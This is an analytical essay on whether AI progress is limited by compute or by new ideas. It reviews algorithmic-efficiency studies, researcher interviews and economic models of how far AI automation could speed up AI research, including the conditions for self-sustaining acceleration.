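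The estimates of $a$ are poor because developers rarely disclose their training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of similarly capable models and finds yearly gains from 2-fold to 400-fold. The same method can give absurd answers. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that is a 240-million-fold improvement.

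A bigger problem for the bottleneck claim is that "better methods" covers everything except compute, including cleaner data and better settings. Methods could account for 59% of progress even if there were almost no new concepts.

### One architecture, one correction and many small gains

Ho estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to trace this gain to individual changes.

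They first took a small modern transformer and swapped out one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the network represents word order. Most of these changes had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap a lot. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they couldn't test, the total stayed under 100-fold.

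They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Suppose that, after subtracting the part of the loss no model can remove, an LSTM's loss falls with compute as $C^{-\alpha}$ and a transformer's as $C^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ larger than $\alpha$. The compute-equivalent gain is then

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}.$$

With exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, for example, the gain grows as $C^{0.2}$, so every hundredfold increase in compute makes the transformer's lead 2.5 times larger. In the experiments, the lead rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one.

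The other change that depends on scale is the balance between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing extra compute between the two that gave too little to text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected the rule in 2022. The two rules give similar results for small models but increasingly different results for larger ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all of this to the compute of a notable model in 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The last column below does not come from their work.

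| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total (log scale) | Kind of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LSTM to transformer** | 352-fold | 72% | A new concept |
| **Chinchilla rebalancing** | 3.7-fold | 16% | Correcting a measured rule |
| **Everything else they counted** | 2.6-fold | 12% | Mostly refinements |
| **Total** | About 3,360-fold | 100% | |

This leaves a factor of 6.5 between their total and Ho's.

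If the table is roughly right, one concept did more for training efficiency than everything else in eleven years, and the second-largest gain came from correcting the Kaplan error, which required no new concept. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the error survived for two years because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it took many expensive runs. An unimaginative agent with a large budget could probably have found it.

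The gains are easier to compare as years of compute growth. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a 352-fold gain is worth a little over four years. A laboratory that trained an LSTM with 2023's compute would have had a model about as good as a transformer trained with 2019's compute. The Chinchilla correction was worth about eleven months of growth, and everything else combined was worth about eight months.

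The transformer was worth four years of progress, but its inventors probably saved the field less time than that, since others might have found it soon afterwards. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason to expect this. It describes a hypothetical 2026 in which nobody had invented the transformer. Someone who then built a very bad transformer might get a hundredfold advantage over LSTMs instead of a thousandfold one, and could hardly fail to notice. Researchers with more compute therefore need less taste to recognise a good idea of this kind.

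It also becomes hard to say how much of the 352-fold gain came from the idea. At $10^{16}$ operations, Gundlach and colleagues put all the algorithmic progress they could account for at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law gives in ten years. The rest of the 352-fold gain appeared only because companies kept buying chips. A series of ever-larger transformers of the same modern design improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against plain transformers, since nobody has changed the algorithm. The "threefold a year" figure may therefore reflect one idea from 2017 and a rising budget rather than a steady supply of new ideas.

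### What the experiments leave out

The largest LSTM in the study had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the headline figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers also know much less about tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might have done better. On the other hand, the study may have underestimated the gains from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain, based on earlier work, but Forethought cites later papers that found sevenfold and twentyfold gains, growing with scale.

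Data is the largest omission. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out six years earlier. Epoch AI asks what could explain such a gain when the two networks are not that different. Better training text may explain much of it. Companies now filter text, pay experts to write it, and generate it with stronger models. In one early experiment with distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's output, the small model kept 97% of the large model's performance with 3% of its training compute. But someone has to train the large model first, so distillation helps laboratories catch up more than it helps the leader advance. Epoch AI also noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

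Byrnes thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have brought only about a tenfold improvement since 2018. Amodei's public estimate is much higher, at around fourfold a year in 2025. He described a constant stream of improvements, many worth about 1.2-fold, some 2-fold and a few 10-fold. Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. For example, when a company buys more chips, the share of time they spend doing useful work might fall from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restored that share to 60%, the company could record a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, even though an outsider would see only the extra chips.

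Language models would contribute more if Amodei's account of progress is right than if Gundlach's is, because agents are good at finding modest gains that are easy to test. It would take about 32 separate 1.2-fold improvements to equal the transformer's 352-fold improvement, or about 48 if they overlapped as much as those in Gundlach's experiments. That is a large number, but not an absurd one for a laboratory with thousands of agents. Demski could therefore still be right that many modest ideas can add up to a great one, despite the finding that historically they mostly didn't.

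### Was reasoning a new idea?

Besides the transformer, the strongest candidate for the most important advance is reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues left it out because it improves answers to problems rather than the loss on text. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its reasoning counterpart. On a set of hard science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Estimates for other benchmarks and models ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain, with a central value around tenfold. For one Claude model, roughly half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer.

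None of the ingredients was new, since reinforcement learning is decades old and chain of thought dates from 2022 at the latest, but the model had changed. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so the model must sometimes succeed for it to work. With 64 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds one time in twenty will succeed at least once on 96% of problems, while a model that succeeds one time in a million will do so on only 0.006%. Epoch AI thinks that this kind of training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Forethought agrees that how well it works probably depends on scale, citing evidence that small models stop improving much sooner, but knows of no experiment that measures the dependence cleanly.

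So "an old idea that scale made workable" seems the better description, though someone still had to find a recipe that worked. If GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model strong enough, the recipe took about eighteen months to arrive, with o1 in September 2024. That is a real delay, but much shorter than the decades people had known about reinforcement learning.

The same episode shows that a forecast that new ideas are needed can come true without implying much delay. In Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, written when GPT-4o was a leading model, Mike Knoop of the ARC Prize said of the ARC-AGI puzzles, "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed." He expected an outsider to supply them. Knoop was right that bigger versions of GPT-4o would not have been enough. But the missing piece was mainly an extra stage of training for the same kind of network, and it came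 from the large laboratories.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find. They measured research productivity by dividing an industry's rate of progress by the number of researchers working on it. Chip makers had kept doubling the density of their chips at about the same pace for decades, but by the end of that period this took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had also fallen in agriculture and medicine.

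*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates how quickly ideas for making AI more efficient run out. Some improvements, such as removing duplicated text from the training data or correcting the Kaplan rule, can be made only once. If efficiency grows as $E^{r}$, where $E$ is all the research effort so far, a smaller $r$ means that ideas run out faster. Tadepalli estimates that $r$ is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Doubling the total effort would then multiply efficiency by 2.1, with a range from 1.4 to 5.7.

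Estimates of this type may contain two errors that bias $r$ in opposite directions. Epoch AI argues that several earlier estimates assumed progress of only threefold a year, which would make $r$ too low. They also counted gains from scaling up the transformer as the work of researchers, which would make $r$ too high.

Forethought doubts that all ideas come from a single pool. If many ideas help only above some amount of compute, each increase in scale opens a pool that nobody has searched. Ideas would then get harder to find at a fixed scale and easier again when the scale increases. Future progress could also be faster or slower than past progress, because nobody knows what the next pool contains.

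Counting researchers also ignores differences in ability, which matter more for concepts than for engineering. Tadepalli points out that the standard economic model treats research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If a few unusual people supply most of the important ideas, a thousand more average researchers, or a thousand copies of an average language model, would add less than the economic model predicts.

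### Nine hundred times the labour

Forethought published the most direct evidence on the bottleneck claim in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, its interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that thirty digital copies replaced each employee, each with the same skills as the original but thinking thirty times as fast. In this scenario, the computing power to run the copies was free, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

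Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. The table shows their answers converted into speed-ups.

| Researcher | Next 3 to 5 years of normal progress | 10 years or more of normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.5 times as fast | 2 to 3 times |
| **2** | 3.3 times | No answer |
| **3** | No answer | 20 times |
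| **4** | 10 times | 2.5 to 3.3 times |
| **5** | 3 times | 5 to 10 times |

These numbers are guesses, and researchers 4 and 5 disagree even about whether the speed-up would shrink or grow with time. But all the estimates are tiny compared with 900. The copies would presumably have 900 times as many ideas as the staff, of the same average quality, so someone who thought ideas were the only serious limit should have given a much larger number.

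The answers could also reflect a shortage of new concepts. If Benson-Tilsen is right that fundamental ideas don't increase in proportion to extra time, copies of the same people, with the same background and habits, might produce even fewer. That shortage would then also keep progress slow, even with 900 times the labour. The researchers did not give this reason, but the thought experiment can't rule it out.

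The interviews also show that compute and ideas are not entirely separate inputs, because researchers who choose better experiments get more out of the same chips. The researchers disagreed widely about how much more. Researcher 3 thought that better prioritisation could speed up a project by 10 to 100 times, researcher 1 put the speedup at 20%, and researcher 4 said it hardly mattered. One suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case a model with excellent research taste could substitute for a great many chips. Another thought that competent people already choose experiments about as well as noisy results allow.

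Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fast progress. They also spoke before any reasoning model existed. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, though a researcher can observe a backlog of experiments directly. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a more recent report, from July 2026, in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing work and putting it back together might also hold up millions of automated researchers.

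### Telling the two limits apart

A laboratory short of compute and one short of new ideas can look alike from outside, since both have busy researchers and slow progress, but they would probably respond differently to some changes.

| Change | If compute is the limit | If insight is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory doubles its chips for experiments | Progress speeds up | It runs more variations on the same ideas |
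| Agents take over all the coding | Little change once the chips are busy | Little change |
| A model starts having ideas as good as the best researchers' | Mostly a longer queue of experiments | Progress speeds up sharply |
| A rival publishes a new architecture | The companies with the most chips benefit most | Everyone moves forward at once |
| Governments cap the size of training runs | Methods also improve more slowly | Methods improve at about the old rate |

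Most of the available data is about faster coding, which does not distinguish between the two. Only the first and third rows are useful for that.

The historical evidence is mixed, but several findings support the view that compute limits progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a member of a University of Chicago team that reviewed past innovations, reports that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Some techniques are useless on small models, as one of Forethought's researchers said of learning from human feedback. Others look good only on small models. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering the training data helps at small scale but stops helping at large scale.

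The transformer fits this pattern less well. In Gundlach's experiments, a modern transformer needed only about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM at around $10^{15}$ operations, which is a few seconds' work for one current AI chip. Researchers could therefore see its promise without a large cluster. The idea was the scarce part of the largest single gain on record, even though most of the gain's value came later from scale. With the Chinchilla correction, compute was scarce, since few could afford to check a rule that anyone could have thought of checking.

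The third row is becoming testable, if OpenAI's staff are right that Codex helped with the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody outside the company can tell whether those ideas improved efficiency as little as AI's measured contributions to the nanoGPT record did, or as much as doubling it. In the September 2026 podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Lambert (2026) asked Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI what laboratories might be seeing internally. Denain did not think their published data was strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration, but said the compute multipliers found by a pretraining team could be an early warning. A list of those multipliers, with their sizes and who or what proposed each one, would be more useful for assessing both sceptical claims than any amount of data on coding.

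### How many ideas are missing

People who have seen the same history disagree about how many more concepts are needed to build superintelligence. Gwern and Astral Codex Ten have defended the scaling view, according to which laboratories may not have to wait for any new ones.

In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). CTech's *Ilya Sutskever* summed up his position as "AI's bottleneck is ideas, not compute". The Decoder (2025) reports his later, weaker claim that scaling will keep producing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" will still be missing. Sutskever has an interest in this view being true, because he runs a company founded on it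 and has far less compute than his former employer.

Hassabis told Big Technology that "one or two" more big breakthroughs may be needed, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He leaned against scaling alone being enough, but was not certain. He has nevertheless kept shortening his forecast. By October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year, as the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In April he had named compute as the biggest bottleneck, which is compatible with thinking an idea is missing if the chips are expected to take longer to arrive than the idea.

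Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI. He agrees with Hassabis that something is missing, but he wants to replace language models rather than add to them. Benson-Tilsen expects that many more ideas will be needed, most of a kind nobody can yet describe.

The best-known survey on the question supports the sceptics' view. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported in March 2025 that 76% of 475 respondents, mostly academics, thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Because the question was about scaling up current approaches, a respondent who expected AGI to need one modest addition could have given the same answer as one who expected it to need fifty years of new theory.

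The historical rate gives a rough check on these views. If the transformer and reasoning are the two large advances since 2012, the field has found one about every seven years. At that pace, Hassabis's one or two breakthroughs would take seven to fourteen years, and Benson-Tilsen's many would take most of a century. A forecast of two to three years therefore requires a further assumption, perhaps that the missing ideas are smaller than the transformer, that the laboratories already have good candidates, or that the much larger number of people now working on AI, with models to help them, will find ideas several times faster than before.

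## Calculating the overall speed-up when the supply of ideas is limited

If language models made all routine research ten times faster while people kept having ideas at the old rate, AI might advance less than twice as fast or fully ten times as fast, depending on which simple model of research is used. Most of these models assume that people have to supply the ideas. The tenfold estimate comes from the one model that assumes a laboratory can find ideas by testing enough candidates.

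### Fixed shares of the work

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and agents do a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster. That share now takes $p/s$ and the rest still takes $1-p$. The overall acceleration is the old time divided by the new:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If 80% of the work is routine and goes ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old time, so $S$ is about 3.6. Even infinitely fast agents would only remove the 0.08, so $S$ cannot exceed 5.

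Conceptual work, which originally took a fifth of the time, now takes 71% of what remains. Doubling its speed would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 5.6 times, while doubling the agents' speed would raise it only to 4.2. Without agents, doubling the speed of conceptual work would have made research just 11% faster. Modest help with ideas therefore speeds up research more as agents improve, and a pessimistic forecast depends heavily on models giving almost no such help.

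METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses a version of this calculation in which automated tasks are never a bottleneck. If agents can do a share $f$ of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest and labour becomes $1/(1-f)$ times as effective. Kwa guessed that $f$ was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which would make labour 1.33 to 2 times as effective.

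That speed-up applies only to labour. In Kwa's model, research output also depends on compute, and output rises with labour raised to a power of roughly 0.1 to 0.35. At a power of 0.2, doubling effective labour raises output by 15%. Automating 99% of the tasks multiplies effective labour by 100 but output by only 2.5. The model still predicts a 300- to 3,000-fold rise in research output by 2035, with compute contributing more of the growth than labour.

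### Partial substitution

The fixed-shares formula leaves no room for a laboratory to change how it works. Real laboratories can partly replace insight with effort. A researcher who doesn't know which of fifty training recipes is best can think harder about it, or can have agents test all fifty. Economists describe this kind of trade with a formula such as

$$Y = \left(0.5\,C^{\rho} + 0.5\,R^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

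where $Y$ is research output, $C$ is conceptual input and $R$ is routine input. The number $\rho$ sets how well one input can stand in for the other. At $\rho = 1$ they are interchangeable and $Y$ is their ordinary average. As $\rho$ falls, the scarcer input counts for more, and when $\rho$ is hugely negative only the scarcer one matters. Many papers instead quote the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which is 0 when neither input can replace the other.

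Suppose both inputs start at 1, and only $R$ rises:

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Output when $R$ rises tenfold | Output when $R$ rises a thousandfold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None at 0 |

The first row uses the fixed-shares formula, with half the work routine. The three cases are fairly close together after a tenfold rise in $R$, but far apart after a thousandfold rise. Noisy data from a laboratory whose routine work has sped up tenfold might therefore fit a low ceiling about as well as no ceiling.

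### Waiting for insights

Suppose a new idea takes three years to arrive, and a field then spends three years exploiting it before the cycle repeats. If agents make exploitation ten times faster, the cycle falls from six years to 3.3, an overall speed-up of 1.8 times. The cycle can't drop below three years, however fast the agents get.

This assumes that nobody can find the next idea until the field has used up the last one. That may be true when researchers find a new method by studying the failures of the old one. But then faster exploitation should also shorten the wait for the next idea, because researchers would see those failures sooner. If the wait lasted a fixed number of experiments rather than a fixed number of years, the whole cycle would shrink to 0.6 years.

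Alternatively, some researchers may look for the next idea while others exploit the current one. Ideas then already arrive every three years. Faster exploitation delivers the benefits of each idea 2.7 years earlier, but it doesn't make later ideas arrive sooner, so there is no lasting acceleration. The figure of 1.8 therefore depends on the assumption that researchers start looking for the next idea only after they have exploited the current one.

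### Researchers with more time

If agents took over everything else, a researcher who now spends 20% of the week on ideas could spend all of it on them. That is five times as many hours. If the number of good ideas grows as hours to the power 0.4, the researcher has

$$5^{0.4} \approx 1.9$$

times as many ideas. This is close to the factor of two that Benson-Tilsen gave as a rough upper limit. The exponent is an assumption, though. At 0.7 the answer is 3.1, and at 1 it is 5. Agents also create work: if half of the freed time goes on checking what they did, the gain at 0.4 falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

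The fixed-shares formula implicitly uses an exponent of 1. Researchers in that example finish 3.6 times as many projects because they spend 3.6 times as many hours a year on the conceptual part. At an exponent of 0.4, those hours would produce only 1.7 times as many ideas. Multiplying the 3.6 by the 1.9 would also count the same freed hours twice.

### Trial and error

On the scaling view, nobody needs an insight as long as the laboratory tests enough candidates. If each candidate works with probability $q$ and the laboratory tests $n$ a year, the average wait is

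$$\frac{1}{qn}$$

years. When one idea in 200 works, 20 tests a year take ten years on average and 200 tests a year take one. The field gets the full tenfold speed-up.

Better research taste has the same effect as more tests. If a laboratory discarded bad candidates well enough that one in 20 of those it tested worked, 20 tests a year would also be enough to find a working one in a year. A comment on *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* defines taste similarly, as how much experimentation a researcher needs for a given amount of progress. The commenter argues that a researcher with enough taste could infer the next design from past experiments.

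Agents that write code ten times faster don't necessarily let a laboratory run ten times as many tests. If the laboratory has chips for only 40 tests a year, the wait falls from ten years to five.

The model fails completely if the needed idea never enters the pool. A laboratory can't see whether its pool has this problem, but failures are evidence of it. Suppose that either one candidate in 200 works or none does, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. After 600 failures, the chance that the pool contains a working idea falls to about 5%. Running 600 tests takes 30 years at 20 a year, but three years at 200 a year. Fast testing would be useful even if the sceptics were right, because people would learn much sooner that they had to look elsewhere.

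### Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, combines partial substitution with a research budget. A field consists of many tasks, of which machines do a share $\gamma$ and people do the rest. AI can improve by taking over more tasks, which raises $\gamma$, or by getting better at the tasks it has, which raises an index of machine productivity, $M$. The rate of progress is proportional to

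$$\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}, \qquad \theta < 0,$$

where $r(j)$ is the output on task $j$, and $\theta$ sets the strength of bottlenecks in the same way as $\rho$ above. The field divides its budget between machines and people so as to progress as fast as possible.

Let $x$ be the share of the budget that goes to machines and other non-labour inputs, about a third in American and OECD statistics. Let $h$ be the share of today's human tasks that people still do after AI has advanced. If machines become infinitely good at all their tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of

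$$\big(h(1-x)\big)^{-1/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\theta}{\theta - 1}.$$

At $\theta = -1$, $b$ is one half, so the exponent is −2.

| Advance in AI | Speed-up at $\theta = -1$ |
|---|---|
| Infinitely good at half of the tasks machines already do | 1.44 |
| Infinitely good at all of the tasks machines already do | 2.25 |
| The same, and takes over 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| The same, and takes over 50% of human tasks | 9 |
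| The same, and takes over 90% of human tasks | 225 |

At this value of $\theta$, a tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, no matter how brilliant it is. Above that share, the required brilliance falls quickly, from about a hundredfold increase in machine productivity if AI takes over 60% of human tasks to about a tenfold increase if it takes over 80%.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) supports a low $\theta$ with an example from economics. A computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up nearly as much. He explains that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

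The model gives a surprisingly large speed-up when only conceptual work is left for people. If people keep a fifth of today's human tasks, the formula gives a speed-up of 56, compared with a limit of 5 in the fixed-shares example. Those tasks used to receive 13% of the budget, so the field can spend 7.5 times as much on them once everything else is nearly free. Partial substitution multiplies the speed-up by another 7.5.

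The first of these factors depends on hiring more people at the going wage. Jones takes wages as given, which is reasonable for a small field that employs ordinary researchers. If only a few people have the ideas that matter, extra money will mostly raise their pay.

Bottlenecks can also slow acceleration when automation is broad. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, models an economy that steadily automates the production of both goods and ideas. Because tasks are poor substitutes for one another, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. Jones and Tonetti calibrated the model to past automation, so it would not capture a sudden jump in what AI can do.

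### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

Benjamin Jones counts choosing a good experiment as one task among many. The AI Futures Model, by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, treats it separately, as part of research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also includes skill at learning from experiments in research taste. In terms of trial and error, automated coding raises $n$ by letting a project run experiments faster, while taste raises $q$ by making each experiment more valuable.

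The forecast has three stages. First, agents become able to replace a company's entire coding staff. Next, their research taste improves until it matches that of the company's best researcher, and they can then do all the research. In the last stage, they improve further without people. Better coding helps less and less as the project runs short of compute for experiments, so the pace of the last stage depends mainly on taste.

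One important input is how much more the best researchers get out of an experiment than the median researcher does. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, originally put this ratio at 3.7. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland has raised it to 4 because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Lifland also raised the parameter for how fast AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, while the two co-authors use 2.69 and 3. One co-author reports a preliminary result in which the model Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with verifiable answers.

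The forecasters then ask whether better taste could sustain an acceleration without extra compute or further gains in coding. That depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case of the 2025 version it doesn't, and each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% each takes at most 0.7 times as long as the last.

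These percentages greatly affect the dates. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 26 years when each takes 20% longer than the last, but only 3.2 years when each takes 0.7 times as long. The 2026 update lowered the estimated probability of very fast outcomes by including the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from a better algorithm.

Lifland and the other forecasters acknowledge that many of the inputs are intuitive guesses. Their assumption that AI taste rises smoothly as models improve, and continues past the best human, is more questionable than any single number. It implies that no concept is permanently out of reach. Benson-Tilsen would object that taste selects among candidate ideas, and that someone still has to think of the right one.

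### When self-improvement compounds

Any help AI gives with AI research speeds up progress to some extent, but the acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement adds more to future research than the next improvement requires. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this balance, not any particular level of intelligence, is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

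The balance depends on the exponent $r$, for which efficiency grows as $E^r$ with total research effort $E$. Suppose agents do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling their efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so effort per year is proportional to efficiency:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} \propto E^{r}.$$

Each doubling of $E$ then takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the previous one. At $r = 0.7$, each doubling takes 23% longer, so progress gradually slows. At $r = 1$, every doubling takes the same time. At $r = 1.9$, each takes a little over half as long as the one before.

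*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The paper also lists possible obstacles, including training runs that last three months or more and a shortage of compute for experiments. At Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07, which is barely above the threshold, each doubling would take only 5% less time than the one before.

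These calculations start from full automation. For the period when people still do some of the tasks, Tadepalli adds a second condition, which is that the share of tasks only people can do must shrink fast enough. Tadepalli measures this by how many times the human limit on research output doubles each time research effort doubles. The estimate is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Self-improvement compounds only if both numbers exceed one, because neither kind of progress can replace the other. Better efficiency alone leaves more and more agents waiting for people, while automating more tasks without better efficiency spreads the same chips over more work. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli does not regard that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion because the inputs are too uncertain.

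### How a fixed human input caps the process

Let $H$ be the share of research tasks that only people can do and $L$ the number of researchers. Even with unlimited automated labour, research output in Tadepalli's model can't exceed

$$L\,H^{-1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

When $\sigma$ is 0, this is $L/H$, because everyone moves to the remaining tasks and each task gets $1/H$ times as much attention. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the abundance of everything else partly makes up for the scarce input, which multiplies the result by another $1/H$. The table shows the limit as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI.

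| Share only people can do | $\sigma = 0$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.61$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 | 62 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | About 2,200 |

The limit of 4 in the first row is twice the ceiling of 2 at $\rho = -1$ in the earlier table, which kept conceptual input fixed. Here, the people who used to do routine work switch to conceptual work, which doubles the conceptual input.

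The limit rises as long as $H$ keeps falling. If $H$ stops falling, research output levels off, so total effort grows by the same amount each year and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Better agents can't restart the acceleration, because the people doing the remaining tasks are already working as fast as they can.

Tadepalli uses METR's data on the length of software and research tasks that models can complete to estimate how fast $H$ falls. Each time that length doubles, models take over about 60% of the remaining human work. A human share of 20% would fall to 8% after one doubling and to about 3% after two. The estimate assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on how long it takes a person.

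Conceptual research may not fit that assumption, since choosing the right project can take only an afternoon and still be beyond a model that handles month-long coding tasks. If there were ideas that models could never have, $H$ would never fall below some floor, and self-improvement would stop compounding however fast efficiency improved. The 49% figure therefore depends on the assumption that no such ideas exist, which the strongest sceptics reject.

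Even with a cap, the speed-up can be very large. With a fifth of the tasks left to people and $\sigma$ at 0.5, research could run up to 25 times as fast, enough to do a decade's work in five months. The sceptical case is stronger if extra hours bring few extra ideas. With the exponent of 0.4 used above, the limit falls from 25 to about 9.5.

### The parameter that matters most

In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether self-improvement compounds, while learning $\sigma$ would remove only 2%. But this ranking holds for a model in which the human-only share shrinks towards zero.

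If the supply of ideas is limited, the share of the work that stays human matters most, because it determines whether the speed-up has a cap. It also affects the near-term speed-up more than the substitution parameter $\rho$ does. With agents ten times as fast, raising the routine share from 50% to 90% increases the fixed-shares acceleration from 1.8 to 5.3. Changing $\rho$ from −1 to 0 in the substitution formula increases the acceleration only from 1.8 to 3.2.

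Very little is known about this share. Kwa's range of 25% to 50% for what agents could do in January came from other forecasting models and from asking around. Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads covers only what AI does now, so it doesn't measure what AI will never do. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back progress.

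The height of the cap depends on $\sigma$, which is also poorly known. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the first estimate based on AI company data, using four leading firms from 2014 to 2024 to measure how well labour and research compute replace each other. They are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but $\sigma$ is close to zero when the model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

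| Source | What can replace what | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | People's contributions to research, in the median scientific field | About 0.5 |
| Tadepalli | Research tasks | 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83 |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Coding tasks | About 0.33 |
| METR | Research tasks | 0, as a deliberately cautious assumption |
| *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* | Labour and research compute | High or close to 0, depending on the model |

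None of these figures measures how well routine work can replace conceptual work. If people still do a fifth of the tasks, the cap on the speed-up ranges from 5 to about 13,000 across Tadepalli's range for $\sigma$, so we can't yet use the formula to distinguish a modest speed-up from an enormous one.

A laboratory could estimate the routine share from its own records by running the fixed-shares formula backwards:

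$$p = \frac{1 - 1/S}{1 - 1/s}.$$

If agents made routine work ten times faster and the laboratory as a whole advanced twice as fast, $p$ would be 56%, and the other 44% of the work would not have sped up. The accuracy of this estimate would depend on both measurements, and the overall speed-up is much harder to measure than the speed-up in routine work.

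## Checking the calculation against measured progress at the laboratories

On November 5, 2026, METR released the most thorough attempt so far to measure how much a whole laboratory has sped up. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

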